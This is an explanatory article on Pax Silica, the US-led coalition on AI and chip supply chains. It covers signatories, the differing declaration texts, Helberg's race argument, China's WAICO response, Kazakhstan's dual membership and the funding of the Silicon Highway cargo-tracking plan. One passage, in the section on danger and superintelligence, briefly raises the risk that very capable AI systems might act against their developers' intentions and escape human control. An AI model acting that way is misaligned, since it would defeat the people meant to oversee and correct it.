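# Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI and semiconductor supply chains

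## What Pax Silica is and who has signed it

Pax Silica is a US-led coalition of governments that aims to secure the supply chains for artificial intelligence, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The US State Department launched it on 12 December 2025 at a summit in Washington, under Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs. Seven countries signed its founding text, the Pax Silica Declaration, that day. By the summer of 2026 it had more than two dozen signatories, including the European Union. The name joins the Latin word for peace to silica, the mineral that yields silicon. The coalition exists largely to reduce reliance on Chinese suppliers, although the declaration never mentions China. Helberg presents the coalition as part of a technological race with Beijing.

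Pax Silica is not based on a treaty, and governments take part in different ways. Signatories have signed the Declaration, while observers and "non-signing partners" attend meetings without signing it. Much of the confusion over who belongs comes from mixing up these categories.

### From ore to data centre

An AI chip starts as quartz. Refiners turn the quartz into extremely pure silicon, grow it into single crystals and slice the crystals into wafers, thin discs about 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, sell roughly half the world's wafers. Chips and the machines around them also need small amounts of gallium, germanium, tungsten, rare earths and other minerals. For many of these, refining is more of a bottleneck than mining. China refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of its gallium, and a rival plant takes years to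 build.

A design firm, most often Nvidia in California, lays out a circuit of tens of billions of transistors, using software that comes mostly from American companies. In lithography, the next step, workers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, usually from a Japanese supplier, and a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. ASML relies on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany.

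In the fabrication plant, the cycle of coating, exposing, etching and depositing new material repeats dozens of times over several months. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, and only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States come near it. An AI processor also needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, which come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The processor and memory are packaged together and installed in a server in a data centre. The scarce inputs for data centres are electricity, land and money, which many countries can offer. The industry calls the resulting processing power "compute". The whole sequence, from minerals to finished AI applications, is the "AI stack".

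China is strongest in refining, near the start of the supply chain, while the United States and its partners control most of the middle stages. Either side can hurt the other by withholding supplies. US officials call reliance on a supplier that might do this for political ends "coercive dependency."

### Earlier American attempts

The US government had worked on these chokepoints for years before 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* sorts these efforts into a "protect" track and a "promote" track. The main "protect" tool is export controls, which ban sales of certain technologies abroad or require a government licence for them. Congress closed gaps in these controls with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, coordinating the policy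 with the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2025 it went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers for access to AI compute. The second Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

The best-known "promote" effort is the 2022 Minerals Security Partnership, through which allied governments coordinate mineral projects. It was still active and adding partners when Pax Silica began, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The Atlantic Council's "promote" category also includes a 2018 programme for digital networks in emerging markets and parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

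These programmes each dealt with one or two layers, and a country could be a favoured partner in one layer and a lesser one in another. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were all in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier and resented a policy of keeping them at least a generation behind the frontier. All three have since signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The coalition covers every layer, appears to pick members for what they can supply, and offers signatories "concierge" help in buying American AI products. The Atlantic Council also stresses that the coalition aims to build an economic order rather than just ask countries to stop dealing with Beijing. That describes the tone fairly, but the text also has a protective part.

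### What the Declaration covers

The signatories of the two-page Declaration encourage partnerships across the technology stack, from energy, mineral refining and logistics through manufacturing, semiconductors and networks to frontier AI models and software. They promise to "endeavour" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Private companies are to do most of the work, and governments are to share incentives, infrastructure and methods for screening investments.

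The text uses the word "AI" five times and "semiconductors" once. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) point that the State Department had always described Pax Silica as an AI initiative first. Carnegie was addressing Indian readers, many of whom had thought it was a group focused on chips.

The protective passages cover trade and security. Signatories want to shield private investment from overcapacity (factories producing far more than the market can absorb) and from dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices). They agree that they need to work together to enforce their own policies protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and they intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices. These passages obviously refer to China, since Western governments have made the same complaints about Chinese industry for years, but signing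 does not require a government to accuse any country.

Signing the Pax Silica Declaration does not oblige a government to do anything. Singapore's digital ministry described it as "non-binding" in its *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The Declaration's operative verbs are "encourage", "believe", "seek" and "intend". There is no budget, deadline or secretariat, and no procedure for dealing with a member that ignores the text.

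### Two wordings

Two versions of the Declaration are in circulation. NE Global printed one as the complete text when it reported on the December 2025 launch. The second paragraph of that version refers to President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy and "enduring economic alliances". The other version, a *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website, lacks that paragraph and is milder in several other places.

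| Subject | NE Global's version | Version on Lithuania's government site |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on suppliers | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Overcapacity | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Protecting technology | from control "by countries or entities of concern" | from "undue access, influence, or control", with no culprit |
| Non-market practices | those "of third countries" | no mention of third countries |
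| Data networks | "only trusted" ones, free from the control of countries of concern | "trusted" ones |

The differences matter because the Lithuanian copy omits the phrase "foreign country of concern", a legal category in the CHIPS and Science Act that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Neither version names China, and the phrase is the closest either comes to doing so.

There is good evidence that the text the founders signed did not include the paragraph about Trump. Australia's Department of Industry published the text a day after the signing, in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), and named all seven founding signatories. Its copy goes straight from the opening sentence to supply chains and does not mention the president. An official copy from a signatory should carry more weight than a news site's, particularly as NE Global also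 wrongly listed the Netherlands and the UAE as signing in December. NE Global may have printed a draft, or a version that Washington released on its own.

The Lithuanian copy comes from a later stage. In *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), a note dated 28 August, Lithuania's Government Chancellery proposed that the country join and recorded that five ministries had agreed to the text. A natural guess is that Washington offered other European governments the same milder wording and that they signed it. It is unclear which wording Qatar, the UAE and India signed.

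### Who has joined, and when

The founders were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A briefing note from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, confirms that the Netherlands and the UAE also attended the launch. Taiwan, Canada and the EU came as guests. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which host ASML and TSMC respectively, the two companies hardest to replace in the supply chain, did not sign at the launch.

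| Date | New signatories | Countries so far, not counting the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| 20 February 2026 | India | 10 |
| 17 March 2026 | Sweden | 11 |
| 16–17 April 2026 | Finland, Philippines | 13 |
| 6 May 2026 | Norway | 14 |
| 23–26 June 2026 | European Union, Germany, Greece, Netherlands (probable), Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal | 25 |
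| 31 July 2026 | Italy | 26 |

With the EU, that makes 27 signatories. Published totals are mostly lower, and the Netherlands seems to account for much of the gap.

At the second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, Helberg announced that the Netherlands had officially joined, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the country as a member the same day, and Lithuania's Government Chancellery named it in August among the states that had signed. Earlier, in the spring of 2026, the Atlantic Council had described the Netherlands as a non-signing partner that had turned down repeated American overtures. It also credited the December launch with eleven signatories, but that was the count after Sweden joined in March.

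Published counts of the signatories, however, suggest that the Netherlands did not sign in June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that the State Department had named ten new countries that week, while the table lists eleven. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after the summit, while the table lists 25 plus the EU. Both figures fit if the Netherlands is left out. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, gives 25 signatories by August. That figure also fits if ITIF left out the Netherlands and either had not yet added Italy or did not count the EU. Even so, the Netherlands probably did sign in June, since the official running the coalition announced it and another government repeated it in a formal document. A statement from the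 Dutch government would be better evidence than either.

At the summit, Helberg himself put the total at 22. Excluding the EU, this matches the fourteen earlier signatories plus the eight countries he named that day, including the Netherlands. El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal were not yet on his list.

Estonia is an observer, although some lists show it as having signed the Declaration in June. Its Foreign Ministry announced in *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) that the country had become an observer on 25 June and had signed a "Declaration on Artificial Intelligence". This was almost certainly the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text on AI policy that 35 governments signed at the summit and that several news reports also called a declaration.

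Italy had not yet joined in June, when Helberg suggested it would soon. It joined on 31 July, and the Lithuanian note from August lists it among the signatories.

Sources differ by two days on when the EU joined. The European Commission signed for the EU and announced it on 25 June in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Lithuania's note gives 25 June as the date of signature, while other accounts have the EU, Germany and Greece joining on 23 June.

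Lithuania was still a candidate in the autumn. Its foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, was in Washington in September for talks on minerals and supply chains, and Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026) reported that the country planned to join. It is unclear whether Lithuania has signed since. Canada has taken part only as an observer.

### What the members bring

Japan and South Korea contribute the most to the middle of the supply chain, with their chip factories, materials and memory chips. The Atlantic Council credits Israel and the United Kingdom with niches in chip design, India with engineers and growing mineral-processing capacity, and Singapore with being a connectivity hub and a regional base for American technology firms. Sweden makes 5G network equipment. Qatar and the UAE have cheap energy and ample state capital to invest.

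Norway offers something similar to what the Gulf states do. In GovConExec's *Norway Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative*, Helberg pointed to its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, and its mineral reserves. The Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* argues that Australia offers the other members more than minerals. It reports that investors announced more than $100 billion of data centre capacity in the country between 2023 and 2025, and that in 2024 only the United States ranked higher as a destination for such investment.

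The countries that have joined since April mostly offer raw materials or transport routes. The Philippines has nickel, copper and cobalt, and has agreed to host an industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila, a plan that has drawn large protests. Chile and Argentina are major lithium producers, and Chile mines more copper than any other country. Panama has the canal. At the June summit, Helberg also announced a joint zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, Jewish Insider reported. The Atlantic Council had warned in the spring that Australia and India could not meet the coalition's mineral needs alone, and the new members partly fill that gap. However, refining is a harder problem than obtaining ore, and most of it still happens in China.

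### Taiwan

Taiwan makes the chips that the coalition depends on, but it has not signed the Declaration. It attended sessions of the first summit as a guest, and the Atlantic Council classes it as a non-signing partner. It instead has a separate joint statement with the United States that ties it to the Declaration and to cooperation on economic security.

The reason for this arrangement is probably diplomatic. Neither the United States nor most of the other signatories recognise Taiwan as a state, and a Taiwanese signature beside theirs would have raised the question of its status for all of them. A bilateral statement avoids this. The practical difference may be small, because the Declaration is not binding and Taiwan can join projects either way. The arrangement does affect membership counts, since Bean includes Taiwan in the grouping while lists of signatories leave it out.

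### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. They were the seven original signatories and the next three to join, Qatar, the UAE and India. No member that joined after February 2026 signed. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were likely to sign within days. It is unclear whether they did.

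The new text defines "sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure", which the December 2025 text mentioned without defining, according to the State Department release reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, components, know-how and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor who stole or bought them a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure means ports, transport and logistics networks, communications, energy systems, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories worry about disruption, hostile control, and outsiders seeing the data that flows through these systems. The release also refers to "Super Intelligence", or SI, supply chains, where the founding text referred to AI.

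The ten governments proposed five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of SI in key economic sectors
- supply chain cooperation across the technology stack
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- SI security and resilience

Like the founding text, the ten-nation agreement does not name China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) noted, though its signatories object to economic coercion, non-market practices and illicit technology transfers. It is also no more binding than the founding text. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, and any concrete measure will need a later decision by the governments. The State Department described it as giving the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it".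 The two definitions provide the baseline, but the path depends on the working groups, and Bureaucracy Times found that the ten governments had left open how they would carry out their commitments.

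## How Washington sees the AI race, and how Beijing answers

Helberg made his main case for Pax Silica in a briefing for foreign journalists in December 2025, a talk at the Hudson Institute on 29 January 2026, and testimony to Congress a month later. The talk at Hudson, a conservative think tank in Washington, is the fullest version, and a transcript appears in the institute's *Pax Silica* (2026).

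### Helberg's argument

Helberg believes the United States has to win on three fronts. It must build the best AI (innovation), get most of the world to use it (market share, which he also calls diffusion), and secure the supplies that both require. If the supplies fail, chips run short, data centres go up more slowly, and American models eventually fall behind.

Helberg blames the weakness of those supplies on decades of complacency in Washington, where officials assumed that trade would bring stability and that supply chains were a purely commercial matter. Meanwhile one country, obviously China, repeatedly dumped goods to sink prices whenever a competitor appeared. Once competitors close, everyone has to buy from the survivor, which can then threaten to stop selling. Helberg calls this using dependency "as a leash". He made the same argument on 24 February at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's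 hearing *Advancing National Security Through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026). According to New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, he told the committee that he had come to talk about "survival", and that the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and who would have to depend on them.

The argument also explains why companies have not fixed the problem themselves. A chip designer sends its plans to a manufacturer and often does not know where the minerals come from. A company that did know, and paid for a refinery outside China, could go bankrupt the next time prices collapsed. Governments acting together might be able to prevent that. At Hudson, Helberg mentioned joint measures against dumping, preferential market access for partners' minerals, and "dependency caps" that would tighten over time, presumably limits on how much of an input may come from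 one supplier.

*A Peace Etched in Silicon*, a Jerusalem Strategic Tribune essay sympathetic to Helberg, points out that no country, including the United States, has every input that advanced AI needs. Helberg put the coalition's share of world chipmaking capacity at about 76 per cent. That figure probably includes Taiwan, which has roughly a fifth of the world's capacity and has not signed the Declaration.

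Helberg told the Hudson audience that this was an "America strategy" and not a China strategy. China still seems to be a large part of it. When a journalist later suggested that he was avoiding the subject of China, he replied that they had spent at least half the conversation on it.

Many people outside the administration also see AI as a race. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the House Select Committee on China in April that the country was in a race whose stakes "could not be higher". *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026) gives the advantage to whoever has the best models running on the best infrastructure. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had joined Helberg at a forum in February to warn about China's manipulation of mineral supplies, according to the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar Discusses Critical Minerals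 Security with Under Secretary Jacob Helberg* (2026).

### What the argument assumes

Helberg's case depends on four assumptions: that a country can win the lead in AI, that the lead rests on physical inputs, that allies should build on American systems, and that speed matters more than regulation.

It is hard to say what winning the AI race would mean. A country can have the largest market share one year and lose it the next, and supply chains need protecting for as long as anyone uses them. A permanent victory would require AI to reach a point where no rival could catch the leader, and Helberg did not argue for this at Hudson. The two governments are also talking while they compete. China's state broadcaster CGTN reported in *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) that they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI in May 2026, after Trump's visit to China.

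Helberg said, "We want everyone on the American stack." He compared AI to an app store, where the one with the most apps wins, and said that exquisite technology nobody uses will not win a race. He conceded that exporting technology lets some of it leak and erodes America's edge, but he thinks safeguards can contain the risk. In the December briefing he defended the sale of some Nvidia chips to China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. The Atlantic Council describes a US export programme with new financing through the World Bank and two US government lenders, and a plan to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with the American stack.

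Partners who accept this offer will depend on the United States instead of China. Helberg told Congress that the coalition would outcompete coercive systems "without becoming them", but the United States has already shown that it can cut partners off. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced the American company Anthropic to disable its two newest models for all foreign nationals, The National reported. The department feared that someone might compromise the models and that they would fall into the wrong hands. But the order also covered users in allied countries, so allies have good reason not to assume that they can safely rely on American systems.

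### The AI Opportunity Statement

Administration officials consistently favor speed over regulation when they talk about AI. At Hudson, Helberg claimed that the EU's AI law "basically ensures" that Europe will not have an AI industry. He told Congress he believed in "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vice President Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" a year earlier in Paris. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether.

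The AI Opportunity Statement, formally the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, turns this attitude into a shared text. Its 35 signatories agreed on three priorities in June 2026:

- They support "pro-innovation" regulation that encourages investment and lets companies test and deploy AI.
- They plan to work together on energy, minerals, skilled workers and semiconductors, and to explore exporting their AI stack jointly to other countries.
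- They want private companies to lead, with help from cross-border venture capital, new data centres, wider access to compute, and both open and closed AI models.

The statement refers several times to "trusted" technology but does not contain the words "safety" or "risk." Helberg said at the summit that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction.

Even so, the signatories endorsed speed less strongly than Washington might have liked. Much of the wording on regulation comes from a US-India text of February 2026, which Helberg quoted in a post that Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation* reproduced. There, the two countries pledged to adopt rules that would let companies "test, deploy, and scale rapidly". The June version drops "rapidly", adds workers, citizens and communities to those the rules should empower, and turns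 the pledge into a statement of support. Signing it does not require a government to repeal anything.

### Danger and superintelligence

Helberg spoke only briefly about AI's dangers at the June summit. He said the administration views danger "in a practical way", as threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security. He added that it had been careful about releasing the most advanced models, so that friends and partners would not come under attack.

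On this view, the danger comes from hostile people who steal AI, misuse it or sabotage the systems it runs on. The remedy is to control who has access, which a country can do while still racing. This view leaves out a worry that many AI researchers share, that very capable systems might act against their developers' intentions. If that risk is serious, going faster could endanger everyone, including the country that wins the race.

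The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 refers to "Super Intelligence" supply chains, the only place where the coalition's language supports the idea of a race with a finish line. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. The State Department release that Times of Oman reported describes an "emerging" superintelligence era, so the ten signatories seem to think such AI is coming. The supply chain still consists of chips, energy, ports and networks, but a chip shortage that would only reduce companies' sales in an ordinary market could decide who builds superintelligence first.

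Outsiders cause nearly all the harms that the new text lists. The proposed working group on "security and resilience" could study how to keep superintelligent systems under human control, but its name suggests the same concern with outsiders.

### Rare earths and chips

China's rare-earth restrictions of 2025 are the best evidence for Helberg's view of dependency. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford stopped a plant in Chicago. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, and claimed the right to license foreign-made goods that contained even tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later, and China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year but kept the April licences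 in place.

This episode strongly supports the assumption that AI leadership rests on physical inputs. It casts some doubt on the assumption that a country can win the AI race, because the United States had the best chips and models and still had to bargain. Both countries also used coercion. China was retaliating in a tariff war, as Stanciuc notes in *Pax Silica* (2026), and the United States had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022. According to Helberg, the crisis at least made American companies start to care about where their supplies came from.

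Chips give the United States similar leverage, because it and its partners control most of the world's chipmaking and Washington decides which Nvidia processors may go to China. This also supports the assumption about physical inputs, since even a Chinese company with excellent engineers needs chips to train and run its models.

Using that leverage could also weaken it, since each restriction gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips. If those chips became good and plentiful enough to export, countries that dislike depending on Washington would have an alternative to the American stack, and a lasting American win would be less likely.

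None of this evidence shows whether speed matters more than regulation, because access to rare earths and chips affects how fast a country can develop AI but has little to do with whether faster development is wise.

### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials say that AI should not be a contest between two powers. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI does not belong exclusively to major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Another spokesperson, Lin Jian, said in July that China opposes dividing countries by ideology and imposing a "technological blockade", and that it wants developing countries to share more of AI's benefits, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16,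 2026* (2026).

This is mainly an argument about fairness. If a few rich countries control the chips and decide who may buy them, poorer countries can only develop AI on those countries' terms. The argument also suits China, which stands to gain customers and diplomatic support. The journalist who questioned Lin mentioned critics who think China is courting the developing world to gain an advantage and call its open-source AI a trap. Lin answered with general principles and did not address the charge directly.

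China's economic argument appears in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a short commentary published on 25 November 2026 in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper. It accuses the ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security. It argues that AI depends on cooperation at every stage, because programmers share open-source code, different countries make different parts of the hardware, and applications need varied markets. It concludes that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and make the signatories' own companies lose customers.

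Much of the commentary is right. The chip supply chain crosses many borders, new refineries outside China will be expensive, and American companies that cannot sell to China lose revenue. But the commentary overstates its case by treating the text as an explicit attempt to exclude China. The signatories do not name China, though it is well known to be the target.

Beijing's bigger problem is that it condemns technological blockades but restricted rare-earth exports twice in 2025. Chinese officials could fairly answer that American chip controls came first. But the April licensing rules applied to every country and hurt carmakers in places that had no part in the tariff war. Those countries have good reason to want other suppliers, whatever they think of Washington.

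### WAICO and Kazakhstan

China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

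WAICO, headquartered in Shanghai, is an intergovernmental organisation, so it has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The benefits for members are much vaguer. They get a seat in a body that says it will follow the UN Charter and consult widely, but Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no chips, money or access to compute. Pax Silica offers investment projects and help with buying American technology, while the US government, which leads it, rejects global governance of AI.

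This difference helps explain why Kazakhstan joined both. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June 2026, and the country signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, argues that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government hopes AI will become an export industry too. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference in July that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI.

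Kazakhstan relies heavily on American technology. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and its two main Kazakh-language models build on models from Meta. Firebird, an American developer, is working with Kazakhstan on a planned $10 billion data centre complex with 100,000 AI chips. China supplies parts of several other layers of the country's AI stack. Kazakhstan had to delay its first supercomputer while it waited for a US export licence, which gives it an obvious reason to keep a second supplier.

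Kazakhstan's dual membership alarmed Washington. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not also belong to a rival framework. The draft does not name China. Stanciuc, summarising the Reuters report, quotes one line from the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether the text would change first.

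The draft clearly departs from what Helberg said in January. At Hudson, a Japanese journalist asked him whether Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Indonesia and others were too close to China to join. He answered that they probably were not, because minerals are less sensitive than chipmaking and "you have to meet people where they are". He also warned that a purity test would soon leave the United States without friends.

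The draft was easy for Beijing to answer. According to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), Lin Jian said on 19 August that all countries have the right to choose their partners. He also called for respect for their digital sovereignty, meaning control over their own computing, data and AI. In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Washington as signalling that being on both sides might not be possible. RUSI reported that Kazakhstan was still in both organisations in late October.

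Kazakhstan was the only signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration to have joined WAICO by October, and the membership lists otherwise look much like two blocs. Even India, Singapore and the UAE, which all trade extensively with China, had not joined. But staying out of a Chinese-led organisation does not mean giving up Chinese technology. Kazakhstan is only one case, but it suggests that a mineral producer with something to offer both sides can refuse to choose, at least while neither side is willing to lose it.

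## Whether the coalition can deliver

The Pax Silica Declaration does not oblige anyone to act, so it can shift supply chains only if it changes what companies and investors do. A company will build a refinery outside China if it can find lenders and buyers who will stay committed when prices fall.

Supporters think the coalition makes that more likely, partly because it covers the whole AI stack in one forum. This lets governments strike bargains across layers. For example, a Gulf state that wants American chips could help pay for a mineral plant in Australia. The Atlantic Council describes the approach as more transactional than the Biden administration's, and reports that at least three members have committed money through their sovereign wealth funds.

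Supporters also prefer investment to treaty obligations. A treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify, while a wealth fund can approve a project in months. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Helberg called the coalition's fund "a really great way to leverage public dollars". A small government contribution is meant to absorb some of the risk, with private investors supplying most of the money.

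### Where the money is

Most of this money is hard to trace beyond the announcements.

| | Announced | Appropriated by Congress | Awarded or committed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million | Probably in part | Unclear | Unclear |
| Investment consortium | Target of $4 trillion | Only the US share would need it | Some wealth fund money, amounts unclear | Unclear |
| Silicon Highway | Up to $50 million | Probably, from older funds | No confirmed award by 17 November 2026 | No confirmed spending |

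Helberg announced the consortium on 23 March 2026. The United States would put in $250 million and manage the pool, alongside the Japanese investor SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) reported that the consortium would bring together as much as $1 trillion in assets under management. Tom's Hardware reported that the funding target was $4 trillion and that the three founding investors already managed roughly $1 trillion.

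Neither figure is a pledge. Assets under management are everything an investor holds, including shares and property unrelated to minerals. Rai, writing for the Gulf business site Zawya, reported that Mubadala had not revealed what it would invest. The American contribution is one four-thousandth of $1 trillion. It could help a few plants, but it can't absorb much of the risk on investment at that scale.

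Three days later the State Department announced the Pax Silica Fund, which seems to involve the same $250 million. It said it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the money from foreign aid, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. That is an early stage, because Congress has to appropriate money and the department then has to commit it by signing an award or contract before it pays anyone. Bureaucracy Times examined public records and could not establish how much of the $250 million had reached any of these stages.

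Some of the money probably exists already. The State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), its call for proposals for the Silicon Highway, describes the fund as including money from the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which Congress created in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The department may therefore be able to start work without a new appropriation.

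Expanding the programme would be harder. The administration asked for about 30 per cent less for foreign operations in fiscal year 2027 than Congress had provided the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). In July the House passed a bill with more money than the administration had requested. Congress then adopted a stopgap law that funds the government, largely at the previous year's levels, until 11 December 2026.

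### The Silicon Highway

The Silicon Highway is a planned system for checking where AI-related cargo came from and who has handled it. The State Department wants to test it in Panama and then extend it to other countries. It would do three things:

1. Software would collect a shipment's paperwork, such as security filings and cargo manifests. An AI system would look for anomalies, score the risk and pass the results to customs, tax and port authorities.
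2. The system would add X-ray images and detailed photographs, and AI models would compare them with the declared contents. A crate might be too dense, for instance, or hold the wrong number of items. Shippers whose goods pass could join a registry and use a "Fast Lane" through customs in participating countries.
3. A log would record the cargo's journey from the freight facility to the destination port. Each entry would carry a cryptographic signature, so that anyone who altered it later would leave evidence.

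A signature shows who made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the entry was true. If a supplier labels Chinese gallium as Korean, the log will preserve the false label. X-rays can catch a wrong quantity, but they can't show which country refined a metal. The department hopes to connect records back to the mine, which would help, but the signed log it describes starts only at the freight facility.

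The department presents the system as an alternative to a logistics platform from "strategic competitors" that could serve as a tool of coercion. The department almost certainly means LOGINK, a Chinese state platform for shipping data. Faster customs clearance could also reward companies for buying from trusted suppliers. But the system would not produce minerals or chips, and a manufacturer that learns its gallium is Chinese would still need another supplier.

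Applications closed on 20 August 2026, and the department hoped to begin the project on 30 September. It described the $50 million as "pending availability of funds". The Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs' official listing, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), shows expected funding of $0 and a maximum award of $50 million. Malay Mail (2026) reported that in August the department was still seeking to work with Congress to commit the money. This may have meant only that the department had to notify Congress, as agencies often must before they commit foreign aid. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a recipient or a start, though it cautioned that its search might have missed an award.

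The $50 million for cargo tracking has to cover Panama and every later country, according to the State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for applicants. If the Panama stage succeeds, the department expects to choose the later countries about a year into the two-year project. It wants other funders to take over after the pilot, but it is unclear who they would be. The money also appears to come out of the $250 million fund that the department announced for minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing. If so, up to a fifth of that fund could go to cargo tracking.

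Control of the system also raises questions. Bureaucracy Times asks who could see the commercial data, how companies would correct errors, and what would happen to shippers that fail to get trusted status. National law would still govern customs decisions. Applicants must disclose whether they run shipping businesses whose cargo the system might score, and the department says it will put any necessary safeguards in the award terms.

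Congress has shown some interest in oversight. In a statement explaining its 2027 spending plans, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica, foreign AI technologies and supply chains, international cooperation on economic security, and American interests. Bureaucracy Times notes that this request is committee guidance and says it had not confirmed that any reporting requirement was enacted. It adds that a broad strategy need not name the recipients of money, so Congress could receive one without learning where the $250 million went.

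### What the critics want

Critics of the coalition's design mostly support its aims. Soon after the launch, Bean, of the think tank ORF America, called the initiative "very much needed" in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*. But Bean found the choice of partners haphazard, and objected that Canada, Taiwan and the EU were only guests and that India was absent. The Atlantic Council later criticized the coalition for having too few mineral producers.

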